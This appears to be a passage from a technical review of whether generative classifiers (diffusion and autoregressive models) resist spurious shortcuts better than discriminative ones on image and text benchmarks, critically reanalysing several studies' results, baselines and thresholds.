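The discriminative classifiers were ResNets of three sizes. The team trained them with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and with randomly cropped and flipped pictures. Besides ERM, they tested three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts:

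- Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to pick the examples that a second network should concentrate on.
- Just Train Twice (JTT) repeats the examples that a first network got wrong.
- Class balancing samples the labels equally. Li and colleagues call this "RWY/DFR" because deep feature reweighting (DFR) without group labels also balances the classes.

The experiments used no group labels for training or model selection. Class-balanced accuracy on in-distribution validation data determined the settings and stopping times, since in practice people rarely know how their data will change. This puts JTT at a disadvantage, because its good results on Waterbirds and CelebA depended on validation images with group labels.

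Model selection on Waterbirds may have indirectly favored models that handle minority examples well. In the standard validation set, half of each class appears on the background typical of the other class, so such models get a higher class-balanced score. If Li and colleagues used that set, every method had this help, so it wouldn't explain the generative classifier's lead.

### Results

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy in later years for FMoW. The best baseline is the discriminative method with the highest shifted accuracy.

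| Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | Best baseline, in-distribution | Best baseline, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 88.1 | 32.9 (JTT) | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 94.1 | 68.9 (class balancing) | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 95.2 | 78.3 (ERM) | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 52.1 | 31.8 (JTT) | 62.8 | 35.8 |

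The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all four datasets and the highest in-distribution accuracy on three. Its lead over ERM ranged from 8 points on FMoW to 47 on Waterbirds.

On CelebA, the generative classifier beats ERM by 19 points but class balancing by half a point. That difference is about one of the 180 test images of blond men, and the margin of error on that group is around seven points. Class balancing also had higher in-distribution accuracy.

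On CelebA, class balancing is probably a fairer baseline than ERM. The diffusion classifier picks the label with the lowest noise-prediction error and leaves out the prior p(y), so it treats blond and non-blond people as equally common. ERM learns that blond hair is rare, which makes it less likely to predict blond. Much of the generative classifier's gain over ERM may therefore come from leaving out the prior and have nothing to do with gender.

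Class balancing didn't help on Waterbirds, where it scored 31.6% in the worst group. The baselines there may be weak. A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on data with the training set's proportions, so ERM's 88.8% suggests that the ResNets had not fully learned even the shortcut. They had too few images to learn much. Fully trained ResNet-50s that start from ImageNet pretraining reach 60.0% to 76.5% in the worst group with ERM, which would shrink the generative classifier's lead from 47 points to between 2.9 and 19.4.

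Li and colleagues trained their baselines from scratch to make the comparison fair, which also made the baselines weaker. Even so, a diffusion model trained on 4,795 pictures scored higher than networks that had also been trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. But people who classify photographs in practice usually start from a pretrained network, and the from-scratch results give little evidence of how the two objectives would compare in that case.

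### Accuracy above the line

A classifier can do better after a shift because it is better overall. To separate this from a real difference in robustness, researchers plot out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, with one point per model. The points for ordinary discriminative models often lie close to a line. On FMoW, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a straight-line fit with an R² of at least 0.98 for both average and worst-region accuracy, meaning that in-distribution accuracy accounts for at least 98% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

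Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose it passes through 90% in-distribution and 60% out-of-distribution. A classifier that scores 90% in-distribution and 70% out-of-distribution has an effective robustness of 10 points. A classifier that improves both scores by moving along the line has an effective robustness of zero.

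By this measure, the four datasets divide differently from the way they do in the table:

| Dataset | Generative classifier compared with the discriminative trend |
|---|---|
| CelebA | Above the line, with similar or lower in-distribution accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | Possibly above the line, but the results are noisy |
| Waterbirds | On the same line, higher on both measures |
| FMoW | On the same line, higher on both measures |

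The generative classifier for online comments was also above the line.

The 47-point gap on Waterbirds shows that the diffusion model recognizes far more waterbirds on land, but the trend predicts that a discriminative network with the same in-distribution accuracy would recognize about as many. The pretrained ERM networks in Liu and colleagues' comparison roughly fit this prediction, with accuracies of 97.3% in-distribution and 72.6% in the worst group, compared with 96.8% and 79.4% for the diffusion model. The Waterbirds and FMoW results are therefore evidence that generative training got more out of a limited training set, but not that a generative classifier uses shortcuts less than an equally accurate discriminative one.

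Each discriminative point in the plots is a separate training run, but the diffusion points are all checkpoints, or saved stages, of a single run. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so ten of them above the line are much weaker evidence than ten independent runs. They also don't show how much the result would change with another random start. Li and colleagues tuned the discriminative baselines extensively but used default settings for the diffusion run, so they didn't get its result by searching for a lucky configuration.

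The same pattern appeared on two further datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, from the BREEDS collection. Both group ImageNet's detailed classes into broader ones and use different detailed classes for training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. Diffusion classifiers trained from scratch were above the line on both datasets, slightly on Living-17 and clearly on Entity-30.

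The discriminative accuracies for BREEDS came from the original BREEDS paper and included some models trained with stronger augmentation or adversarial training. This makes the comparison harder for the generative classifier but also less controlled. BREEDS has no labelled spurious feature, so a higher score on unfamiliar breeds could come from learning better what dogs have in common rather than from ignoring a particular shortcut.

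### Model size

The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. To test whether size explains the difference in results, Li and colleagues compared ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further improvement. In their text experiment, they matched the sizes of the two kinds of classifier and still found a difference.

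This makes size an unlikely explanation, though ResNet-152, at about 60 million parameters, is still far smaller than the diffusion model. Larger discriminative networks can also do worse on minority groups, as Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020.

Size had mixed effects on the generative classifiers too. On FMoW, larger diffusion models did better both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. On Camelyon17, one model did significantly better on images from the new hospital than a model 5.5 times its size, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They saw overfitting directly on Waterbirds, where classification accuracy fell when the error in predicting noise on validation images began to rise.

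### Replacing the pretrained encoder

The diffusion model started from random parameters, but the encoder that compresses the images had already been trained on other images. The ResNets had no pretrained components.

Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarize data with fewer numbers. They cut each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, each with 192 colour values, and kept the four combinations of those values that vary most across the dataset's patches. This encoding uses no images from outside the dataset. They then trained new diffusion models on the encoded images. The table gives the results from the conference version of their paper.

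| Encoder | Waterbirds in-distribution | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA in-distribution | CelebA worst group | Camelyon17 in-distribution | Camelyon17 new hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | 96.8 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| PCA | 93.8 | 61.7 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 98.7 | 93.8 |

They conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect, since PCA did better on two of the three datasets. That is fair for CelebA and Camelyon17, but on Waterbirds, switching to PCA lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.7 points to 61.7%, a loss of more than a third of the original lead over ERM. The remaining 29.5-point lead is still large, but 61.7% is no better than ERM achieves with a pretrained ResNet.

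The pretrained encoder may have brought in knowledge about birds, but the fall could also have occurred because PCA codes each patch separately and discards fine details, such as the shape of a bill, that the encoder keeps. Testing an encoder pretrained without animal images would help to separate these explanations, as would training ResNets on the same compressed images as the diffusion model. Li and colleagues report no PCA result for FMoW.

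### A pretrained ResNet on CelebA

Li and colleagues also ran the opposite check, which gives the discriminative side an advantage, by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. It did better than the ResNets trained from scratch, but the diffusion model was still well above the pretrained ResNet's trend. They call this comparison preliminary, and it covers only one dataset.

Other results make the gap look less certain. In SubpopBench, a pretrained ResNet-50 trained on CelebA with classes sampled equally reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% without any group labels, compared with 69.4% for the diffusion model. The two studies may differ in their settings, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, a discriminative network with pretraining and balanced classes seems to do at least as well in the worst group, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

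### Generated pictures as an audit

A generative classifier can also produce images of each class, which gives researchers another way to look for shortcuts. Li and colleagues saved the CelebA model at several points in training and used each saved version to generate a picture of a blond person from the same random noise. The image from the last version showed a blond man. They take this as a sign that the model linked hair colour less strongly with gender by the end of training.

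One starting noise is weak evidence. In the training set, 5.7% of blond people are men, so a model that copied the correlation exactly would still draw a man in about one of every 18 pictures of blond people. A better audit would generate thousands of these pictures and count the men. A share well above 5.7% would show that the model had weakened the correlation, and one well below that it had exaggerated it.

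Even then, the pictures wouldn't settle how the model classifies. The earliest CelebA model drew faces with obvious flaws but already had a class-balanced accuracy of 90%. Li and colleagues explain why this is possible with a simple construction. Take any generative classifier and mix its distribution with another one that ignores the label:

p̃(x|y) = λ × p(x|y) + (1 − λ) × p_other(x)

The second term is the same for every label, so the label with the highest p(x|y) also has the highest p̃(x|y), and the predictions don't change. But if λ is 0.01, 99 out of 100 generated pictures come from p_other and may not resemble anything in the dataset.

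Li and colleagues write that generating a feature is sufficient, but not necessary, to show that the model uses it for classification. The construction also casts doubt on whether it is sufficient. If p_other produced pictures of hats, the model would draw hats under every label without using them to choose between labels. A generated feature is evidence only if it appears more often under one label than another. A more direct test of a suspected shortcut is to edit a real picture and see whether the prediction changes.

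### Transformers on both sides

The ResNets and the diffusion model differ in architecture as well as in objective, a criticism Kasa and colleagues make of much of the evidence for generative classifiers. Architecture alone could affect the results, since a U-shaped denoising network like Li and colleagues' combines fine detail and overall layout differently from a ResNet.

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) made a closer comparison in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*. They trained transformers of similar size from scratch for both objectives and, like Li and colleagues, selected models by class-balanced in-distribution accuracy. They averaged the discriminative models' results over three random seeds. They tested CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW, but not Waterbirds, where Li and colleagues had found the largest gap.

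Their diffusion classifier is a diffusion transformer (DiT). They also tested RandAR, which divides a picture into 256 tokens and, like Parti, predicts them one at a time. One version predicts the tokens row by row, and another can predict them in any order. The table gives results for the smaller of two model sizes, in per cent. The equal-margin loss is one of the losses that Puli and colleagues designed to discourage shortcuts.

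| Transformer | Camelyon17 in-distribution | Camelyon17 new hospital | CelebA worst group | FMoW in-distribution | FMoW worst region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 94.6 | 58.1 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Class balancing | 94.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 29.1 | 13.9 |
| Equal-margin loss | 93.8 | 66.7 | 46.1 | – | – |
| DiT | 99.2 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 28.1 |
| RandAR, row by row | 99.0 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 20.5 |
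| RandAR, random orders | 99.2 | 78.3 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 27.6 |

The diffusion classifier again outperforms ERM on CelebA and FMoW. On CelebA it now also clearly beats class balancing, by 17.5 points. These results partly answer the architecture objection, since the diffusion classifier and the baselines are all transformers.

However, the weak-baseline objection applies even more strongly here. Transformers usually need more data than ResNets, and these discriminative ones did badly, with in-distribution accuracy of 31.0% on FMoW compared with 51.1% for Li and colleagues' ResNets. On CelebA, the class-balanced ResNet had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, while the best generative classifier in the rerun, the larger RandAR, reached 63.9%. On FMoW, the ResNet trained with JTT had lower in-distribution accuracy than DiT but higher worst-region accuracy (31.8% against 28.1%). This agrees with Li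 and colleagues' finding that generative classifiers have no effective robustness on FMoW.

The two studies disagree on Camelyon17. Li and colleagues' diffusion model scored 90.8% at the new hospital. DiT scored 58.6%, about the same as ERM, and the larger DiT scored 52.5%, slightly below ERM's 53.8% and close to guessing. Both DiTs were more than 99% accurate at the training hospitals, but that accuracy did not carry over to the new one.

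Across the two studies, eight generative models scored at least 98.3% in-distribution on Camelyon17, but their accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 50.1% to 93.8%. A generative objective evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to a change of hospital. Among the larger RandAR models, switching from row-by-row to random-order prediction, both generative, raised accuracy at the new hospital from 50.1% to 76.3%. With such large variation and only one test hospital, Camelyon17 is poor evidence for either side until someone repeats the generative runs with several seeds and tests them on data from more hospitals.

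### Why the order of prediction matters

RandAR's random orders may also help explain how a generative classifier comes to rely on one part of a picture. When the model predicts tokens in a single order, a few informative tokens can dominate the score. Later tokens are easier to guess from their neighbours, so the label adds little. In another order, different parts of the picture come first, and the model has to predict them mostly from the label.

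Sudakov and colleagues therefore score each picture under K random orders π₁ to π_K and average the log-likelihoods:

score(y) = (1/K) × Σₖ log p(x|πₖ, y)

They use the same orders for every label, just as diffusion classifiers use the same noise. For models trained on ImageNet, using 20 orders instead of one raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9%, and accuracy on sketches from 28.9% to 40.9%. Maps of the tokens that favoured the correct label showed isolated parts of the object with one order and more of its shape with 20. This fits the idea that averaging over orders makes the classifier depend less on any single cue, but the researchers didn't test this with a known shortcut.

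Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, tested a model that predicts a small, coarse version of a picture, then finer ones. On ImageNet sketches it scored 34.0%, against 53.7% for a diffusion classifier and 45.5% for a ResNet-50. They suggest that the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from training on noisy pictures rather than from the generative objective.

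RandAR is a counterexample to the simplest form of that explanation. With 20 orders, it scored higher on sketches than a DiT of the same size (40.9% against 36.1%), even though it isn't a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues had also fine-tuned their model to separate the labels more sharply, which lowered its score on sketches. Noise may well help diffusion classifiers, since it gave a ResNet-50 a stronger shape bias, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

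### The cost of classifying a picture

Li and colleagues call the computation needed to use diffusion classifiers "impractically high". To classify an image in a task with two labels, their classifier needs 200 runs of a 395-million-parameter network, while a ResNet needs one run of a much smaller network.

Autoregressive models reduce this computation because they give a likelihood in one run per label and token order. With 20 orders, RandAR needs 20 runs per label, compared with the 250 that Sudakov and colleagues used for DiT. On ImageNet, RandAR was up to 25 times faster than DiT and more accurate. Chen and colleagues went further by using coarse versions of a picture to rule out most labels before calculating full likelihoods. On 100 ImageNet classes, their classifier was about one percentage point less accurate than the diffusion classifier and needed 89 times less computation, though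 still over 1,000 times as much as a ResNet-50.

Other methods keep the diffusion model and test fewer labels. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the labels in a tree, scores broad categories first and follows only the promising branches. This took 980 seconds per ImageNet picture with slightly better accuracy than the standard method, or 650 seconds with a 1.5-point loss of accuracy. Such pruning saves a lot of time with ImageNet's 1,000 labels but none on Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon17, which have only two labels each.

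A discriminative network can also produce the shortlist. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a small CLIP model to select 20 candidate labels for each picture, Stable Diffusion's ImageNet accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6% and the time per picture fell sharply. However, the discriminative network may itself rely on shortcuts. If a misleading background causes it to leave out the correct label, the diffusion classifier cannot choose that label.

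## Toxic comments and restyled film reviews: two studies with opposite results

Generative classifiers for text need far less compute than diffusion classifiers for images, because a language model needs only one run per label. Li and colleagues and Kasa and colleagues both tested them on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not toxic. The generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than the discriminative ones in Li's study but lower in Kasa's. Kasa's team got the same result with film reviews that they had rewritten in two styles.

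### Putting the label before or after the text

An autoregressive language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. To turn such a model into a generative classifier, Li and colleagues add one special token per label to its vocabulary and put the correct one at the start of every training text. The model then learns to predict the text given the label. For a text of n tokens,

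log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y), summed from i = 1 to n

To classify a new text, the program runs the model once with each label token in front, adds up the log-probabilities of the words and chooses the label with the higher total. Take the comment "That is stupid", with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability after "toxic" | Probability after "not toxic" |
|---|---:|---:|
| That | 0.02 | 0.03 |
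| is | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| stupid | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −9.72 | −11.62 |

The total for "toxic" is higher by 1.90, which means the comment is 6.7 times as likely under that label. Bayes' rule also requires the prior. If 11.4% of comments are toxic, the prior favours "not toxic" by log(0.886/0.114) = 2.05. That is slightly more than 1.90, so the classifier labels the comment "not toxic", with a 46% probability that it is toxic. Without the prior, it would label the comment "toxic".

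Neither paper is entirely clear about the prior. Li and colleagues leave it out when they describe their text classifier but include it in the general algorithm in their appendix. Kasa and colleagues write that they assume equal priors, but the sum in their formula starts with the label token, whose probability would reintroduce the prior.

The label can also go at the end. In training, the model still predicts every word, so it learns p(x), and then it predicts the label from the whole text, which is p(y|x). To classify a text, the program runs the model once and compares the probabilities of the label tokens as the next token. Kasa and colleagues call this a pseudo-generative classifier, because it is trained generatively but classifies like a discriminative model. They also tested a masked version, in which a BERT-style model learns to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides.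 The label at the end is always hidden.

### The comments and their groups

CivilComments records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black and white. A classifier might treat the mention of an identity as evidence about whether the comment is toxic. Combining the eight identities with the two toxicity labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Kasa and colleagues used a version with about 269,000 comments for training, 45,000 for validation and 134,000 for testing.

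About 11% of the test comments are toxic. Kasa's team don't report this share, but it follows from the scores of two of their classifiers that seem to have labelled every comment "not toxic".

"Toxic" is the rare label here, like blond hair in CelebA, and a classifier can easily underpredict a rare label, so the worst group will probably be toxic comments about one of the identities. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset therefore depends on how readily the classifier predicts "toxic", as well as on any shortcut involving identities.

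### Three ways to train one transformer

Li and colleagues compare a generative classifier with baselines whose learning rate, dropout rate and weight decay they tuned. The baselines are encoders, transformers that read the whole text in both directions, with 67 million parameters. The generative classifier is an autoregressive transformer with 42 million parameters. The models in the last three rows of the table have the same architecture and number of parameters, and differ only in what they learn to predict.

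| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encoder, ERM | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Encoder, Learning from Failure | 87.9 | 49.4 |
| Encoder, Just Train Twice | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Encoder, class balancing | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Autoregressive, p(y\|x) only | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Autoregressive, label last: p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Autoregressive, label first: p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

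Compared with a classifier of the same architecture, the label-first model gains 25.7 points in the worst group but loses 11.6 points on average. Compared with the class-balanced encoder, it gains only 3.3 points in the worst group and loses 10.3 on average, so anyone choosing a classifier for real comments would probably prefer the encoder.

The two ordinary discriminative classifiers, the ERM encoder and the autoregressive model trained on p(y|x), also differ by 17.6 points in the worst group. So architecture and tuning can matter almost as much as the training objective did in the matched comparison.

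The label-last row tests whether the label-first model classifies minority examples better because learning to predict text improves a model's features in general, as pretraining does. If so, adding p(x) to the discriminative objective should also have helped. It changed worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points, and Li and colleagues reject the explanation. The label-first model's higher worst-group accuracy must depend on predicting the text given the label, or on how the classifier turns two likelihoods into an answer.

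Within the generative family, going from 15 to 42 million parameters improved both average and worst-group accuracy.

### Gradients on majority and minority comments

Discriminative training is supposed to stop learning from majority examples once a shortcut fits them. Li and colleagues looked for this on CivilComments by measuring the norm of each comment's gradient,

‖∇_θ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

which shows how strongly that comment pushes on the model's parameters θ. They averaged the norms separately for the majority and for a minority group, toxic comments about Black people. They then divided by the majority average at epoch 5 (the fifth pass through the data), so that they could compare two models with different kinds of loss.

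In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient norms quickly shrank towards zero, while the minority group's started high and shrank later. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar gradient norms throughout training, and these rose slightly.

This confirms the first half of the argument, that a discriminative classifier stops getting signal from majority examples. It is weaker evidence for the second half, that a generative classifier uses its signal to learn core features. Li and colleagues note that a generative model can always make a single text more likely, so its gradient for that text never disappears. But much of that gradient may concern spelling, grammar and topic, which have little to do with toxicity.

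The label-last model strengthens this doubt. It also has to predict every word of every comment, so its gradients should persist too, although the paper doesn't report them. Yet its worst-group accuracy was no better than the purely discriminative model's, so a persistent gradient is evidently not enough to improve it. The gradient of log p(x|toxic) − log p(x|not toxic) would be more informative, since only this difference affects the classifier's answer.

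### GPT-2 against BERT

Kasa and colleagues compared BERT, an encoder, with GPT-2, an autoregressive language model from 2019. They trained three sizes of each from scratch and fine-tuned the standard pretrained versions. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Classifier | Small (3.3M) | Medium (30.3M) | Large (120.4M) | Pretrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
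| BERT, discriminative | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked model, label last | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The label-first GPT-2 has lower worst-group accuracy than BERT in every column. Kasa and colleagues describe the small model's 0.0% as a complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. A simpler explanation is that the model labeled every comment "not toxic", which would score 0% on the toxic comments about each of the eight identities.

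The paper's other figures allow a check. Let p be the share of comments that are not toxic. A classifier that always answers "not toxic" has an accuracy of p. Its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p) on that label and 0 on the other, so its weighted F1, the average of the two scores weighted by how common each label is, equals 2p²/(1 + p). With p = 0.886 this is about 0.832, within rounding error of the reported 0.833. The small masked model, which has a different architecture, has exactly the same accuracy, weighted F1 and worst-group accuracy. Two models are unlikely to match on all three unless both gave the same answer to every comment. If so, 11.4% of the comments are toxic.

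The small column is therefore not evidence about identity shortcuts, because a classifier that gives every comment the same answer also ignores identity. In the other three columns, the label-first GPT-2 trails BERT by 16.2, 5.5 and 12.0 points. Those gaps could reflect a real weakness, but each comes from a single random seed. The pretrained GPT-2's average accuracy of 88.3% is also slightly below the 88.6% from always answering "not toxic".

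The label-last results are harder to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, whose label-last model did no better than a discriminative one. In Kasa and colleagues' study, the medium and large label-last GPT-2 models beat BERT by about 10 and 12 points. Kasa and colleagues conclude that how a model produces its answer is central to whether it relies on shortcuts. But GPT-2 and BERT have different architectures, and the team didn't train a GPT-2 on p(y|x) alone, so that difference could explain the gain. With pretrained weights, the label-last GPT-2 was about four points behind BERT.

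### A shifted threshold

The two studies roughly agree about discriminative classifiers on CivilComments. Under ordinary training, these classifiers have average accuracies of 91% to 93% and worst-group accuracies of 36% to 53%. The studies disagree about the label-first model. Li and colleagues report 79.8% on average and 61.4% in the worst group, while the large GPT-2 in the other study scored 90.0% and 36.7%. The ten-point difference in average accuracy suggests that one classifier answered "toxic" much more readily than the other. The explanation that follows is an inference from the published numbers, and neither team tested it.

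Suppose a classifier gives each comment a score. Scores average 2 for toxic comments and 0 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 11.4% of comments are toxic. The table shows this classifier with two thresholds. The higher one gives the best average accuracy, and the lower one is set as if the two labels were equally common.

| Threshold | Toxic comments right | Other comments right | Average accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
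|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.03 | 49% | 98% | 92% | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.86 |

Reducing the threshold lowers average accuracy by 8 points and raises accuracy on toxic comments by 35. The classifier has learned nothing new, since it still ranks the comments in the same order. In the matched comparison by Li and colleagues, switching from p(y|x) to p(x|y) lowered average accuracy by 12 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 26. A lower threshold could account for part of those changes, or conceivably all of them.

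The two studies also used different rules to choose a model. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally and ranks the second row higher. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives the common label most of the weight and ranks the first row higher. Versions of a model saved at different points in training can favour different labels, so the two rules could select quite different classifiers from the same run.

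The selection rule can't be the whole explanation, because the discriminative classifiers in the first study went through the same selection and kept average accuracies of about 90%. A missing prior might explain why only the generative classifier's average accuracy fell. Without the prior, an accurate model labels a comment toxic whenever the comment's probability of being toxic exceeds 11.4%, instead of 50%. A missing prior may also have helped the diffusion classifier on CelebA.

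Still, the prior shifts the log-odds by only 2.05, and small errors can add up to more than that over a long comment. If the model's estimate of the label's effect on log-probability is off by 0.05 in the same direction for each of 100 tokens, the total is off by 5. Such errors could push a classifier towards either label, and might explain why GPT-2 rarely predicted "toxic" even though Kasa and colleagues say they used equal priors.

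Class balancing should also remove the prior from a discriminative classifier, yet it lowered the encoder's average accuracy by only half a point. The small drop doesn't rule out the threshold explanation, because balancing may have little effect on a network that already fits its training examples, as with group DRO on CelebA. Moving the threshold after training avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues' claim that the label-first classifier has effective robustness on CivilComments has the same problem. That measure is based on the assumption that a less accurate classifier also does worse on the minority. When one label is rare, lowering the threshold reduces average accuracy but raises accuracy on the rare label, so almost any discriminative classifier could rise above the usual trend this way.

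A comparison at matched thresholds would decide the matter:

1. Train one transformer in three ways, on p(y|x) alone, with the label last and with the label first, using several random seeds.
2. Save the log-odds that each model gives to every comment.
3. On the validation set, set each model's threshold so that all three label the same share of comments toxic.
4. Compare worst-group accuracy on the test set, and repeat for a range of shares.

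If the three curves coincide, the gain in the first study came from the threshold. If the label-first curve is higher, the training objective helps. If it is lower, Kasa and colleagues are right about this dataset. A first version would need no new training, because both teams already have trained models. For example, one could lower the threshold of the autoregressive p(y|x) model until its average accuracy fell to 79.8% and check whether its worst-group accuracy reached 61.4%.

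### Film reviews in two styles

The second experiment by Kasa and colleagues largely avoids this difficulty because its labels are nearly balanced. It uses SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, each either positive or negative. The team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, rewrite the sentences in Generation Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. "An edgy thriller that delivers a surprising punch" became "lowkey intense" in the slang version and "a thrilling yarn" in the Shakespearean one.

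In training, positive reviews mostly had the slang style and negative ones the Shakespearean style. The team varied the strength of this link from 50/50, where style does not predict sentiment, to 90/10, where nine in ten reviews have the style linked to their label. At test time, they assigned styles at random. The two labels and two styles make four groups.

The label-first GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every strength of the spurious correlation, and the gap grew as the correlation became stronger. At 90/10, GPT-2 fell to nearly zero and BERT to about 27%, although both were about 90% accurate overall. The pattern held for all model sizes and amounts of training data.

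The overall accuracy of 90% was presumably measured on reviews that kept the training link between style and sentiment. It can't come from the randomly styled test set, where a model that scores near zero on one of the four equal-sized groups could reach at most about 75% overall, and BERT could reach at most 82%. A classifier that used only style would score exactly 90% on reviews with the training link and 0% on those where style and sentiment conflict, which is about what GPT-2 scored.

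As with the spurious feature in the Gaussian data, even a perfect model of the training data would often predict the label that matches the style. With a 90/10 split, the sentiment words must favour the correct label by more than nine to one to outweigh a conflicting style. Many short sentences are less clear than that, so we should expect low worst-group accuracy from both models, but GPT-2's much lower accuracy still needs explaining.

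One possible reason is that GPT-2 counts the style more than once. Restyling a review changes almost every word, while the sentiment may depend on only one or two. A good autoregressive model can identify the style from the first few words, and later slang is then about equally likely under either label. If the model fits less well, each word can add a little more evidence for the label that usually goes with the style. An excess of 0.2 on each of 20 words adds 4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 55. Naive Bayes makes the same error with correlated features. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

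Kasa and colleagues considered whether GPT-2 might be worse at reading Shakespearean English. They argue that this would lower accuracy equally on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews, whereas accuracy collapsed where style and sentiment conflict. Their argument assumes that a model guesses at random when it can't follow the text. But most Shakespearean reviews in the 90/10 training data are negative, so a model trained on that data would do better to guess "negative", which would be right for the negative reviews and wrong for the positive ones. This would still be a shortcut, but it would be caused by poor reading rather than the generative objective.

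The 50/50 condition supports this doubt, because GPT-2 already had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT when style did not predict the label. Part of the gap therefore has nothing to do with a style shortcut. The widening of the gap is better evidence, since it shows that GPT-2's worst-group accuracy drops more than BERT's as style becomes more predictive. It also agrees with the team's results on Gaussian data. Attributing this effect to the training objective would require a comparison with a GPT-2 trained on p(y|x) alone, as on CivilComments.

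### Small training sets

Generative classifiers have a clearer advantage when labelled text is scarce. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of transformer from scratch on nine text datasets, using 128 to 4,096 examples or the full training set. The five kinds were encoders, masked models, the two autoregressive forms, and text diffusion models, which hide tokens step by step and learn to restore them. They trained each kind in three sizes with three random seeds, for a total of 2,835 runs.

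The outcome depended on the size of the model as well as the amount of data:

| Model size | Few training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Text diffusion best | Encoder ahead of text diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first and text diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked model best |

The label-first form generally did better than the label-last form on small training sets and worse on large ones. The poor results with one layer are consistent with those of the small GPT-2 on CivilComments, which also had one layer and seems never to have learned the task. *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (Makroo, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports average F1 scores for a similar set of experiments. The label-first model's average rose from 0.315 with one layer to 0.542 with 12, while the encoder's best average was 0.562, with six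 layers.

These results can't by themselves explain the advantage that Li and colleagues found, because CivilComments has 269,000 training comments. A single minority group may be far smaller, and learning from few examples could help there. But the tests on the nine datasets used data from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't show whether it does.

The same experiments also tested how well models trained on the full datasets handled damaged text. The researchers deleted or replaced random tokens and recorded how much damage it took to lower F1 by 10%. For 12-layer models, it took deleting 37.8% of tokens for the label-first classifier, 51.1% for the encoder and 54.4% for text diffusion. With replaced tokens, the figures were 28.9%, 32.2% and 35.6%. The two generative classifiers, label-first and text diffusion, again behaved quite differently, although random damage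 is not a shortcut.

Label-first classifiers also reveal more about their training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training set. Makroo and colleagues report that the strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.81 against label-first classifiers, compared with 0.62 against discriminative classifiers.

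## Changed backgrounds: Stable Diffusion against OpenCLIP

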